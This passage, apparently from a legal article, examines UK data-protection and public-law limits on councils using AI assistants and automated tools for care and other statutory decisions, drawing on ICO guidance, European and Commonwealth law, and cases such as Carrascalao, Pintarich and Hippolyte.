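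Organisations often misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* adds that many had described their tools as decision support. Thirty employers is a small group, and recruiters sifting thousands of applications are under different pressures from social workers. Even so, a supplier's label, or a line in a council's public record that its tool "does not automate decisions", is weak evidence of what happens in practice. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human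 involvement inconsistently.

Note-taking tools will usually fall outside Articles 22A to 22D because, in the ICO's view, using generative AI to summarise a meeting is unlikely in most cases to have a legal or similarly significant effect. Triage tools are more likely to fall within them. The ICO gives the example of a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by predicted urgency, which is covered if no human is meaningfully involved in the triage. A council tool that closes a request for a care assessment because it predicts that the caller has no needs would be hard to distinguish from the hospital system.

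### The four safeguards

When an organisation takes a significant decision based solely on automated processing, Article 22C requires it to have measures that give the person affected information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains that the information must concern the individual decision, so a general privacy notice is not enough. Someone refused a loan might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified. The ICO also expects the organisation to understand the rules or factors that influenced the result, and recommends a system that can produce an audit trail of its key decision points. This standard is hard for a language model to meet because its account of its own reasons may be unreliable.

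Human intervention under Article 22C happens after the decision, at the person's request, whereas human involvement under Article 22A happens before the decision and determines whether Article 22C applies. The reviewer must be able to change the result, and should have the original facts and anything new the person has sent in. The organisation has one month to act on a request, or up to three if the request is complex or the person has made several. The ICO thinks there may be a problem with the system if reviewers regularly overturn its decisions.

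### Health data

Article 22B sets a stricter rule for significant decisions based even partly on special category data, which includes information about health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation. An organisation may not make these decisions by solely automated means unless it meets one of a short list of conditions. The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) stresses that even a small amount of this data triggers the rule. Special category data can include information that a system has inferred, rightly or wrongly, if the organisation intended the inference or treats the person differently because of it.

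This rule applies to all care decisions, because a council needs health data to apply the eligibility test, which starts with impairment or illness. Nearly all special-needs files also contain health data. A referral might record only that a child is slow to read, but the council must seek medical advice once it begins an assessment for an EHC plan.

The first condition is that the decision rests entirely on data that the person has explicitly consented to let the organisation process. The person must give consent freely and be able to withdraw it. Someone who needs care from the only body with a duty to arrange it is badly placed to refuse, and a man with dementia may lack the mental capacity to agree. Another condition covers decisions that are necessary for a contract, which excludes an assessment of needs. The remaining condition for councils is that the decision is "required or authorised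 by law", and they must also show that using the data is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

In the ICO's view, a body may be able to rely on a general statutory or common-law power to make automated decisions if automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to achieve its purpose. The ICO does not think an Act has to mention automated decisions.

The ICO's worked example is a financial firm that looks for fraud, so it does not fully answer the question for public bodies. Unlike a private firm deciding whether a transaction is suspicious, a council needs an Act of Parliament that establishes who may decide. If the Care Act allows only the council's officers and other authorised persons to decide on eligibility, the law has not authorised software to decide, and the council fails the Article 22B condition for the same reason that it would lose a claim for unlawful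 delegation. The Department for Work and Pensions is better placed because the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefits decisions, but the department would still need to satisfy the public-interest requirement.

### Why compliance does not make a decision lawful

Articles 22A to 22D restrict what private companies and public bodies may do with personal data, but they do not give anyone a statutory power. Suppose a council let an AI assistant decide eligibility by itself, told every applicant how it worked and offered a human review within a month. The council would have provided all four safeguards but would still have no authority under the Care Act for the original decision. If a social worker then reviewed the case and reached her own conclusion, that would be a new decision, which might be lawful.

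When Parliament relaxed the rules in 2025, it did not mention the holders of statutory powers in Articles 22A to 22D. When it has wanted to let a public body decide by computer, it has said so in the legislation about that body. The text therefore does not support the argument, which a government lawyer might make, that by relaxing the rules Parliament accepted that public bodies would automate more of their decisions and so implied that they may.

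More commonly, an official is meaningfully involved, and Article 22C does not apply. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that this is so even if AI materially influenced the outcome. Huq frames the separate public law question as whether the official had a sufficient basis for relying on the system's output. She could have been thoroughly involved and still have applied a score too rigidly or overlooked something the statute required her to consider.

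Article 22D of the UK GDPR lets the Secretary of State make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, about what counts as meaningful human involvement. Regulations might treat a supervisor's approval as meaningful in a specified type of case. That would settle the position under the UK GDPR but could widen the gap between it and the common law, because a court hearing a judicial review would still apply the common-law test of whether a human had really decided.

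Article 22C entitles a claimant to an explanation of a decision only if a machine made it alone. If an official decided on a machine's recommendation, the claimant has no such right, though the common law or another statute may require reasons. An organisation therefore has a motive to put a human at the end of the process and call the decision assisted.

### *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

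The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit-reference agency. After a lender refused a woman a loan because of her SCHUFA score, she asked the agency to explain the score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that lenders made the decisions and that it only supplied them with information.

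The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was poor. On the agency's argument, nobody would have owed the woman an explanation, because the agency would have made no decision and the bank would have been unable to explain the agency's calculation.

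An AI-drafted recommendation that officials almost always adopt closely resembles that score. But the court was concerned with two organisations that could each hold the other responsible, whereas a council that runs the tool and takes the decision has no one else to hold responsible. The court also did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" entitles a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result in their case. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard, but it might be enough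 to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. This requirement is relevant to public bodies that have accepted confidentiality clauses from software suppliers.

Under section 6 of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, neither judgment binds courts in the United Kingdom, because the Court of Justice decided both after the end of 2020. Courts may still have regard to them.

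*SCHUFA* has lost some of its authority because Parliament has replaced the article it interpreted. A claimant could still rely on it, since "decision" remains undefined and the ICO's draft reading is at least as broad as the EU court's. The public body would reply that the significant decision is its own, and that Parliament told people to consider profiling when judging whether a human was meaningfully involved, which would make little sense if the profile were already the decision. The public body probably has the better argument if an official examined the case properly. If not, the claimant hardly needs *SCHUFA*, because the decision had no meaningful human involvement anyway. The judgment would help a claimant most where a separate company scores people and the public body follows the score.

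*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should be more persuasive, because it concerned the right of access in Article 15, which UK law has kept. But it is mainly useful against solely automated decisions, so it may not help someone whose case an official really decided.

### Countries that regulate discretion itself

Data-protection law treats value judgements and fixed rules in much the same way. Several European countries also have separate rules on whether a machine may exercise discretion. These rules differ on whether officials can exercise discretion in advance by writing it into a program, a question English courts have not yet considered.

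Germany has the strictest rule. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG) has allowed a public authority to issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The rationale is that a machine can be trusted to apply a rule that leads to one answer, but weighing an individual's circumstances takes a human mind. The section applies only to fully automated decisions, so an official may use software to prepare a decision that she then makes.

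The exclusion in section 35a does not cover every decision that applies a vague legal term. German lawyers distinguish discretion, which is a choice of what to do once the legal conditions are met, from a margin of assessment, which exists where the law leaves the final word on a vague term to the authority. Exam marks are a standard example of the latter. Most vague terms carry no such margin, and a court decides for itself whether the authority applied them correctly. A German court might well treat "significant impact" as one of these terms. Section 35a would then not exclude automation on this ground, even though reasonable people could disagree about whether an impact is significant. The authority would still need legislation that permitted the automation.

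Social benefits come under a different provision, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, which does not mention discretion. An authority may fully automate a decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it must consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss. The need for discretion will usually be a reason to involve an official. But the section leaves the authority to identify the cases that need it, and a system built to process claims without officials may be poor at identifying them.

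A 2023 amendment to Finland's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority decide a matter automatically if it has assessed beforehand that nothing in the matter needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. For example, a social worker could decide whether an impact is significant, and the computer could then work out the rest and issue the decision. The automatic part must follow processing rules that people drew up beforehand from the applicable law, which excludes a machine-learning model that forms its own criteria. Anyone unhappy with the result must generally be able to ask a human to reconsider it free of charge. The reform followed years of concern that nobody could be held responsible for automated decisions, because the Finnish constitution makes officials personally answerable for the lawfulness of what they do. These rules do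 not cover software that only helps an official who decides the case herself.

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council considered a challenge by members of parliament to a law that let public authorities base more individual decisions solely on an algorithm. The members argued in part that officials would be handing over their power to make rules. The Council disagreed, because the authority had to fix the rules and criteria in advance and the algorithm could apply only existing law. It also relied on the law's safeguards, which required the authority to tell people that an algorithm had been used and barred it from using sensitive data, such as health data, or deciding an administrative appeal by algorithm alone. The Council said the authority must also be able to explain to the person, in detail and in a form they can understand, how the processing worked in their case. An algorithm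 that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval therefore cannot be the sole basis of a decision.

In April 2020, the Council ruled on algorithm-assisted decisions in Parcoursup, the national platform through which French students apply to university. Many universities used their own algorithms to help rank applicants. The law kept these algorithms secret to protect the confidentiality of the selection panels' deliberations, and a students' union objected. The Council accepted the secrecy during the process, partly because no university could decide by algorithm alone and a panel had to assess each application on its merits. But it held that once the process is over, every university must publish its criteria and state how far it used an algorithm to apply them. English councils have no equivalent duty, but they could easily publish the same information about the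 prompts in an assessment tool.

Italy's Council of State, its highest administrative court, changed its position on automating discretionary decisions in 2019. A recruitment drive under a 2015 school reform had used an algorithm to post teachers around the country, and some were sent far from home despite closer vacancies. In April, the court approved of automation for standardised procedures but said that officials must exercise any discretion when they design the algorithm, leaving none to the computer. It ruled for the teachers because nobody could explain how the algorithm had produced their postings. In December, the court saw no reason in principle to exclude discretionary decisions from automation. It required instead that people be able to understand the algorithm, that it not discriminate, and that a human be able to check, confirm or reject its result.

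The December approach is more realistic about modern software, and it applies the same principles to assisted decisions. But it depends on a human being willing and able to reject the machine's answer. The April approach resembles *Rogers and Shaw* and relies on the people who write the rules. That suits postings, where officials can say in advance how to rank distance against seniority, but they cannot settle a test like "significant impact" that way.

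### Proposals for reform

The first new instrument in the United Kingdom is likely to be a statutory code of practice from the ICO on AI and automated decision-making. It will have more weight than ordinary guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant proceedings (Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026), but it will still be a code about data protection.

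The Law Commission's project directly concerns administrative law. The Commission's *14th Programme of Law Reform* (2025) calls a coherent framework for these systems arguably "the most significant current challenge in public law", and says it remains unclear whether a public body may lawfully use one to discharge a particular statutory function. The Commission will first identify the main systems in government and the legal barriers they face, then work on general solutions and with individual departments. It might recommend an overarching legal framework, separate reforms for particular departments or a guide to best practice. Only legislation could supply authority that an existing Act withholds, so a guide would not change what councils may lawfully delegate. The Commission's *Business Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) lists the project among 20 under way in April 2026, with no publication date.

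In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights described the present law as "patchy and confused" and called for faster action, an AI Bill and a new regulator. It also wants the companies that build AI systems to take more of the responsibility for preventing harm, which would matter to councils that buy tools whose inner workings they cannot inspect. The government does not have to accept the committee's recommendations.

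New Zealand's justice minister requested a similar review in April 2026. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) gives as one reason that, without a clear framework, some agencies take legal risks and others avoid useful technology out of unnecessary caution. The terms of reference expressly include systems that recommend an outcome to a human, score a person or filter cases. The Commission will consider whether legislation should authorise such uses and whether assisted decisions need the same safeguards as fully automated ones. It plans to consult in 2027 and report by mid-2028.

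Australia's proposals came out of the Robodebt scandal, in which the government used averaged income data to demand benefit repayments that many people did not owe. In 2023, a royal commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations and publication of the underlying rules so that independent experts could examine them. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework between November 2024 and January 2025. Many Australian Acts treat a computer's decision as the decision of a named official, and the department asked what safeguards should accompany them.

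From 10 December 2026, a narrower Australian reform will require federal agencies and larger businesses to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in a computer program to make decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests. The duty also applies when the program does something "substantially and directly related" to making the decision, so an agency cannot avoid it simply by having an official approve the program's recommendation.

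## Telling an official's own decision from a rubber stamp

An officer who has authority to decide fails to use it if she approves whatever the AI assistant proposes. Nobody with the legal power has then made the decision, even though her name is on the decision letter. Data-protection law addresses this through its test of meaningful human involvement. The common law addressed it much earlier, in cases about ministers and councils that let someone else decide for them.

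### Advice and dictation

In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a council had licensed a cinema on condition that it showed only films certified by the British Board of Film Censors, a body set up by the film industry. The High Court held the condition invalid because the council could not hand its judgement to "a third person or body not possessed of statutory or constitutional authority", a phrase that Sales quotes in his discussion of automated systems. But in *Mills v London County Council* (1925), the court upheld a very similar condition because the council had kept the right to allow films that the Board had not passed. A council may therefore follow an outside body's view in almost every case, as long as it remains free to depart from that view.

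That freedom has to be real. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel from good farmland and appealed to the housing minister after the council refused planning permission. The housing minister's policy was to reject such appeals unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection. He did not, so the housing minister dismissed the appeal, and the court quashed the decision. The housing minister was entitled to have a policy and to give great weight to his colleague's opinion, but he had let that opinion decide an appeal that Parliament had given him to decide. Sales's example of outright abdication is *ex parte Walsh* (1992), in which the Home Secretary acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice.

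An official who weighs an AI-drafted recommendation and finds it persuasive has taken advice, and these cases allow her to do so every time. If the recommendation is her only reason, the assistant has dictated the outcome. In *Lavender*, the dictation was clear from the decision letter, because the only reason in it was the agriculture minister's objection. An AI-drafted letter will rarely be so revealing, because the assistant can write "I have carefully considered your circumstances" in the official's name before she has opened the file.

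Calling a tool advisory therefore gives a council no more protection here than under data-protection law. Cordingley (2026), in *AI in local decision-making*, argues that what matters is whether the workflow encourages scrutiny or "passive acceptance".

Treating the assistant's draft as advice also affects what the official must disclose. The Independent's *Law Report / No disclosure of 'in-house' advice* covers a 1994 case about a child's special educational needs. The Court of Appeal held that a minister deciding an appeal did not have to disclose his officials' advice unless it raised a new point that the parties had had no chance to address. A court would probably treat an AI-drafted recommendation as the same kind of internal material. But if the assistant adds something from outside the file, such as a general claim about how quickly dementia progresses, and the official relies on it,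 fairness may require her to put it to the man or his family first.

### Three markers of real oversight

Sales draws on the advice cases to suggest when an official may lawfully use an automated system to help her exercise a discretion. She should be able to show that her oversight was meaningful rather than token, that she had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that she considered all the relevant data. Sales set out this list in a lecture, so it does not bind courts, and he said only that using such a system in these circumstances "could" be lawful.

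In the example of the man with dementia, the social worker would show meaningful oversight by comparing the proposed finding with what she had seen in his home. The same comparison would show it under the data-protection test. It would help if she had written down her own view before seeing the proposed finding, because a note written afterwards could simply repeat it.

Her authority to change the outcome depends on the council's scheme of delegation and on how the council has set up the work. If she can accept a draft with one click but needs a manager's approval and a written justification to reject it, she formally has the authority but has a strong incentive not to use it. To be competent, she needs not only a professional qualification but also enough understanding of the Care Act's three-part test to notice when a fluent draft has skipped part of it, and she has to know what sort of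 mistakes the assistant makes.

The marker about relevant data is the hardest to apply, because an AI assistant is useful largely because it saves the official from reading everything. The social worker at least heard the conversation, but a manager who approves the assessment may have read only the assistant's draft and not the transcript. Taken literally, Sales's wording would require the manager to read the transcript too. Courts have not required that much of ministers, who have long made decisions from summaries.

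### Deciding from a summary

The leading case on summaries is *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), in which an Australian minister had to decide whether to grant land to an Aboriginal land trust. A mining company had written to the government to correct an official report that understated how far the grant would affect its uranium deposit, but officials left the correction out of the minister's briefing. The High Court of Australia held the decision invalid. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that a minister may rely on a summary instead of reading all the papers, but the summary must bring to the minister's attention every fact that the law requires him to consider, unless the fact is "insignificant or insubstantial".

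English law is similar. *National Association of Health Stores and Another v Department of Health* (2005) concerned a ban on kava-kava, a herbal remedy. The claimants complained that officials had left relevant information out of the minister's briefing, and the government replied that the minister was treated as knowing whatever the officials knew. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because a minister who takes a decision personally has to know enough to take it. The claimants still lost, since the law did not require the minister to consider the missing information. The court also indicated that it would have required the briefing itself rather than a précis.

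In that case, the government wanted to rely on its officials' knowledge to defend a decision. In *Peko-Wallsend*, the correction in the department's files counted against the minister. A council that uses an AI assistant could lose on both points. Suppose the transcript records that the man has stopped going to his chess club, and the draft omits it. The council could not defend the manager's decision by saying the information was in its system. If a civil servant's knowledge does not count as the minister's, the manager can hardly be treated as knowing what is in a transcript that only software has processed. The claimant, however, could point out that the council had the information all along. The omission would matter in law only if the Care Act required the manager to consider the lost activity and it was significant enough to bear on the assessment.

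Courts do quash decisions because of inadequate briefings. In 2021 the High Court quashed ministerial approval for a road tunnel near Stonehenge, partly because the ministers' briefing had not covered the scheme's effect on some nearby heritage sites (Hutton, Grogan and colleagues, *The Stonehenge Tunnel case*). A successful challenge on this ground may lead only to a better-informed decision with the same result. The government approved the tunnel again in July 2023, and the High Court refused permission for a new challenge (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Save Stonehenge v Secretary of State for Transport Press Summary*, 2024).

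### Seven hundred pages in 48 minutes

An official may have all the relevant papers in front of her and still not consider them. The Federal Court of Australia dealt with such a case in *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017). Mr Carrascalao and Mr Taulahi were in immigration detention because the minister had cancelled their visas. At 4.15 pm on 14 December 2016, a court set the cancellations aside and ordered the men's immediate release. The department wanted the visas cancelled again before it had to release the men.

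Officials emailed some 370 pages on Mr Carrascalao to the minister's office at 7.37 pm and some 330 pages on Mr Taulahi at 7.43 pm. Each bundle included nine or ten pages of draft reasons. The minister cancelled Mr Taulahi's visa at 8.18 pm and Mr Carrascalao's at 8.25 pm, citing their links to motorcycle gangs and, in Mr Carrascalao's case, his criminal record. He signed both sets of reasons without changing them.

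The minister made the second decision 48 minutes after the first email. In that time, staff also had to print the papers, and at 8.08 pm officials sent revised documents on Mr Carrascalao because of typing errors. The bundles overlapped, since both contained that afternoon's 65-page judgment. Even so, if the minister had read without pause throughout, he would have had about four seconds for each page. The court held, in a passage that Migration Alliance (2017) quotes, that he had not had enough time for the "active intellectual process required by law". It set both decisions aside.

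The minister's lawyers argued that he could rely on summaries and that he already knew both cases, having cancelled the same visas seven or eight months earlier. The court accepted that both points were relevant, but the minister gave no evidence about what he remembered or how he had considered the papers. The court held the decisions invalid even though he had signed pages confirming that he had considered all the information, and the reasons repeatedly used words such as "noted" and "considered".

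The court also described three limits on a minister's use of summaries, all of which would apply to a summary by an AI assistant. If a summary leaves out something material, a court may infer that the minister did not consider the case properly. Summarising an argument, such as a daughter's letter about why her father is not safe alone, is riskier than summarising facts, because the argument may lose its force. The last limit applies where the summary advises consulting the originals, as the department's submissions did. Many AI assistants display a warning to check their output against the source, and an official who ignores it will find it harder to argue that reading the draft was enough.

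An official may also be unable to rely on someone else's reading of the papers. The Federal Court of Australia recalled a 1996 case in which a minister had a personal duty to consider certain representations. His adviser had read them but had not discussed them with him, and the minister lost. An AI assistant that has processed a transcript is in much the same position as that adviser.

Few claimants are likely to win as those in *Carrascalao* did. The court stressed that it would not make such a finding lightly, that the claimant needs clear evidence, and that judges must not end up reviewing the merits. Careful consideration was more important in this case because only the minister personally could use the power and the men had no right to a hearing beforehand. The court could also reconstruct the evening minute by minute from emails and affidavits, some of which the Chief Justice had ordered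 the government to produce because it had not released the men.

Donnelly (2018) agrees that the minister did not engage in an active intellectual process overall, but finds it paradoxical that the court went to some lengths to show that he did on part of the case. AI-drafted decisions could raise the same puzzle if the reasons deal carefully with every issue but the official who signed them had no time to think about any of the issues.

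In *Chetcuti* (2019), the Federal Court of Australia said that a claimant who lacks evidence can ask the court to draw an inference from the minister's failure to explain how he considered the decision, or to issue subpoenas requiring the minister or others to testify. In England, the duty of candour ought to produce the same information more simply, provided the claimant knows to ask about it.

### The letter in *Pintarich*

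Joseph Pintarich's case concerned a letter whose contents the official had not intended, whereas the minister in *Carrascalao* had meant to cancel the visas, whether or not he had thought about them. In November 2014, Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, roughly $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The request went to an official, Mr Celantano, who discussed payment with Mr Pintarich by telephone. According to Mr Celantano's note, Mr Pintarich would pay the tax while the office considered the interest. Mr Pintarich remembered Mr Celantano telling him that if he paid by February, it would "be all over and done with". He asked for this in writing so he could take it to his bank.

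Mr Celantano keyed some information into a template, and a computer system generated a letter and sent it without his reading it first. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of $839,115.43, which included interest, by 30 January 2015. Mr Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the due date. The office later told him that he still owed the interest, and in 2016 it agreed to waive only part of it. He argued that the office had already waived nearly all the interest in the letter and could not decide again.

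In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia dismissed Mr Pintarich's appeal by two to one. All three judges thought he had given the letter its natural reading. But the majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that a decision to waive the interest required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of that conclusion. Mr Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and he wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive more than $75,000. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and might leave people unsure whether they could rely on official letters, but thought the situation was unlikely to arise very often.

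Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Mr Celantano had the necessary authority, was dealing with the request and had deliberately created the letter. To Justice Kerr, this was no different from dictating a letter, getting back a version containing a mistake and signing it unchecked. He said that letting officials disown a decision because their thoughts had not matched their words would "turn on its head fundamental principles of administrative law". He doubted that such cases would stay rare, because government was automating more of its decisions. He also noted that the bank had relied on the letter when it lent the money.

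The Federal Court of Australia refused to let Mr Pintarich argue instead that the letter had created a contract, or that the tax office had to honour a statement he had relied on, because he had not raised these points at trial. In October 2018, the High Court declined to hear a further appeal. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, calls that refusal a missed opportunity. She reports that a senior tax official admitted to senators that the episode was not a good look and promised steps to make computer-generated letters reliable.

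The majority's test can hurt the people it appears to protect. It gives a claimant a good argument against an AI-drafted refusal that no official considered, because there may have been no decision. But it also lets a public body withdraw a favourable letter by proving that its official was careless. Suppose a social worker means to offer the man with dementia four hours of care a week, but the AI assistant drafts a letter offering 14 and she sends it unread. On the majority's approach, the council could argue that it never decided on 14 hours, even if his daughter had taken a job because of the letter.

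An English court would not have to follow *Pintarich* and might reach a fairer result through legitimate expectation, the doctrine that lets courts hold a public body to a clear promise. The case is also narrow, because Mr Celantano had never reached any view on the interest. An official who reads a recommendation, understands it and approves it has reached a conclusion, however quickly. A court would still have to decide, as in *Carrascalao*, whether she gave it enough thought.

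### Canada's Chinook tool

Canadian visa applicants have raised similar suspicions about Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that the immigration department developed. It displays information from many applications together and helps officers write refusal notes from standard wording. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023 FC 464), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that artificial intelligence in Chinook had made the decision. The Federal Court found on the evidence that a visa officer had made it. The judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, although the department maintains that Chinook does not use any. In his view, the court had to decide whether the refusal was reasonable on the record, regardless of any use of AI, and he dismissed the claim.

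*Haghshenas* is encouraging for public bodies, but the judge's approach does not fit English law well. Under the non-delegation rule in *Barnard*, even a reasonable refusal is unlawful if the officer left the decision to the software. The finding in *Haghshenas* that an officer had decided also depended on the evidence, and timings like those in *Carrascalao* might have led to a different finding.

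### How often people defer to software

Research on automation bias gives some idea of how officials are likely to treat an AI-drafted recommendation. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) cites Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 review of 74 papers, which found a "fairly robust and generic effect" across research fields. The bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the software has failed to flag.

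Experiments on public-sector decisions have produced less clear results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands in 2020 and 2021, with 2,854 people in total. Participants imagined they were school board members deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. They received a written evaluation of each teacher and a numerical prediction of future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the number and others that a person had.

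Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the human expert in any of the experiments, and the civil servants in the third were less likely to. The researchers linked this to a then-recent scandal over an algorithm that the Dutch tax authorities had used to pick out benefits applicants for scrutiny. More troublingly, participants in the second experiment were more likely to rely on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name.

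These findings give a public lawyer only limited reassurance, because the researchers compared deference to software with deference to people. An official who defers equally to both has still let someone else decide, as the housing minister did in *Lavender*.

An AI assistant may also be more persuasive than a bare number, because it gives reasons. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors a language model's advice on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. All 44 had trained in using AI, but those given the flawed advice scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others. The trial was small, and diagnosis usually has a right answer, while the question of whether an impact is "significant" does not.

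People do correct software in some conditions. Research that Kazim and Tomlinson describe suggests that people trust it less once they have seen it make mistakes, and check it more closely when missing an error would have serious consequences. They defer to it more when they are juggling several tasks, the task is complex or the output is hard to verify. They may also defer more when the work is so undemanding that they stop paying attention. In one study, explaining why a system might make mistakes increased people's trust in it, even when that trust was unwarranted, so training officials about a tool's weaknesses could backfire.

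A draft care assessment is hard to verify. An official can easily correct a wrong date, because the right one is in the file. But if the draft understates a man's loneliness, she has nothing so definite to check it against and has to rely on her own judgement, which the draft may already have influenced.

A claimant will not always have to prove automation bias. Kazim and Tomlinson point out that if an official overlooked a relevant fact, the claimant can rely on that failure whatever caused it. Proof of bias matters more when the complaint is about a pattern, for instance if every case a triage tool marks as high-risk ends in an adverse decision. The claimant would then need data on how often officials depart from the tool, and public bodies might not collect or publish it.

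### Ten minutes for each case

Suppose a manager has 45 AI-drafted assessments to approve in a working day of 450 minutes. If she takes no breaks, she has ten minutes for each. At 240 words a minute, a fairly typical reading speed, she can read 2,400 words in that time if she never stops to think. If the draft is 1,200 words long, she has five minutes left, enough to read 1,200 words of evidence. A 60-page file with 400 words on each page would take her 100 minutes, so she can read only a twentieth of it. The transcript of an hour's conversation might contain 9,000 words and take nearly 40 minutes to read.

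These figures would not prove that she rubber-stamped anything. A social worker who had spent 90 minutes in the man's home might review the draft properly in ten minutes, because she would already know much of the file. The manager might also spend five minutes on each of 40 straightforward cases, which would leave 50 minutes for each of the other five. But if the assistant identifies the straightforward cases, the manager may give least attention to the cases it has misjudged.

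A court would need records of individual cases to find out what she actually did. Edits are the most obvious evidence, if the council keeps the assistant's first draft as well as the final version. If the manager changed the finding or added a paragraph about the chess club, she was probably thinking for herself. Spelling corrections show much less. A draft without edits is ambiguous, because she may have considered it carefully and agreed with every word.

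Override rates can reveal a pattern across many cases. If officials accepted all of the last 2,000 recommendations, a court would want to know why, although a good tool working on easy cases might produce the same figure. Nobody can state the correct override rate for a question on which reasonable people differ, but it is useful to compare the rate with how often two officials disagreed before the council introduced the tool. If they used to disagree about one case in ten and now accept every draft, the tool has probably replaced some of their judgement.

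Software logs may also show when an official opened the draft and the underlying documents, and for how long. Very short times can be powerful evidence that she did not consider the case herself, as they were in *Carrascalao*, but she may have read a paper copy or discussed the case with a colleague. Long times are weaker evidence that she did consider it, because a document can stay open while she is away from her desk. If officials know that the council counts their edits or the time they spend, some will make unnecessary changes or leave files open.

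The most useful record may be a short note in which the official explains, in her own words and before she sees the assistant's recommendation, what she would decide and why. A court could then compare her view with the recommendation. But she could write the same stock wording in every file, and the notes would use some of the time the council bought the assistant to save.

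## Keeping discretion open when a tool applies rules or scores

An official who believes that a rule or a score has already settled the answer fetters her discretion, and can act unlawfully even after considering the whole file carefully. Public bodies may have policies, and those that handle thousands of cases could hardly manage without them. But a person with something unusual to say must still be able to reach someone who will consider it and can act on it.

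### The rule in *Kynoch* and *British Oxygen*

In *R v Port of London Authority, ex parte Kynoch* (1919), a company that owned land beside the Thames wanted to build a deep-water wharf. The Authority refused permission because Parliament had given it the job of providing such facilities. The court upheld the refusal because the Authority had fully considered the application on its merits. Lord Justice Bankes said that an authority may adopt a policy for legitimate reasons, tell an applicant about it, hear him, and then refuse him unless his case is exceptional. But it may not adopt a rule against hearing any application of a particular kind, whoever makes it.

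The House of Lords allowed firmer rules in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). The Board of Trade could pay businesses a grant, normally 20% of the cost of new plant, but refused grants for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, so at least £800,000 was at stake. Lord Reid saw no great difference between a policy and a rule. He thought a ministry that had dealt with many similar applications would almost certainly have developed a precise policy. The ministry only had to be "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say", which did not require an oral hearing. The House of Lords upheld the £25 rule because officials had carefully considered everything the company told them.

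A recent Home Office case shows that a public body can fail this standard, even though it can look undemanding because the Board listened and changed nothing.

### What *Hippolyte* requires

Jeanell Hippolyte's father came to Britain in 1956. She came from St Lucia in 2000, aged 17, and studied, but left after the Home Office told her that being a student would give her no claim to stay. She later applied to settle under the Windrush Scheme, which the government set up in 2018 to help long-settled Commonwealth citizens and some of their children. The Home Office refused because she had not lived in the country continuously since arriving. Her lawyers pointed out that the Immigration Act 1971 let the Home Secretary allow her to stay anyway. The department replied that it had not thought it appropriate to use this discretion "as mandatory requirements have not been met".

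The Court of Appeal in *Hippolyte v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025) read "as" to mean "because", and held that the department had failed to consider using its discretion. Ms Hippolyte needed the discretion because she did not meet the scheme's requirements. The department also argued that she had used the wrong form. Lord Justice Singh replied that a policy on how to apply can also be too rigid. For example, if a public body accepted applications only online, it might shut out someone without a computer who wrote a letter. The department could not limit itself to the reasons listed in its guidance either, because there are "no factors that the Secretary of State can close her ears to". Ms Hippolyte won her appeal, although the court accepted that the Home Secretary might lawfully refuse her again.

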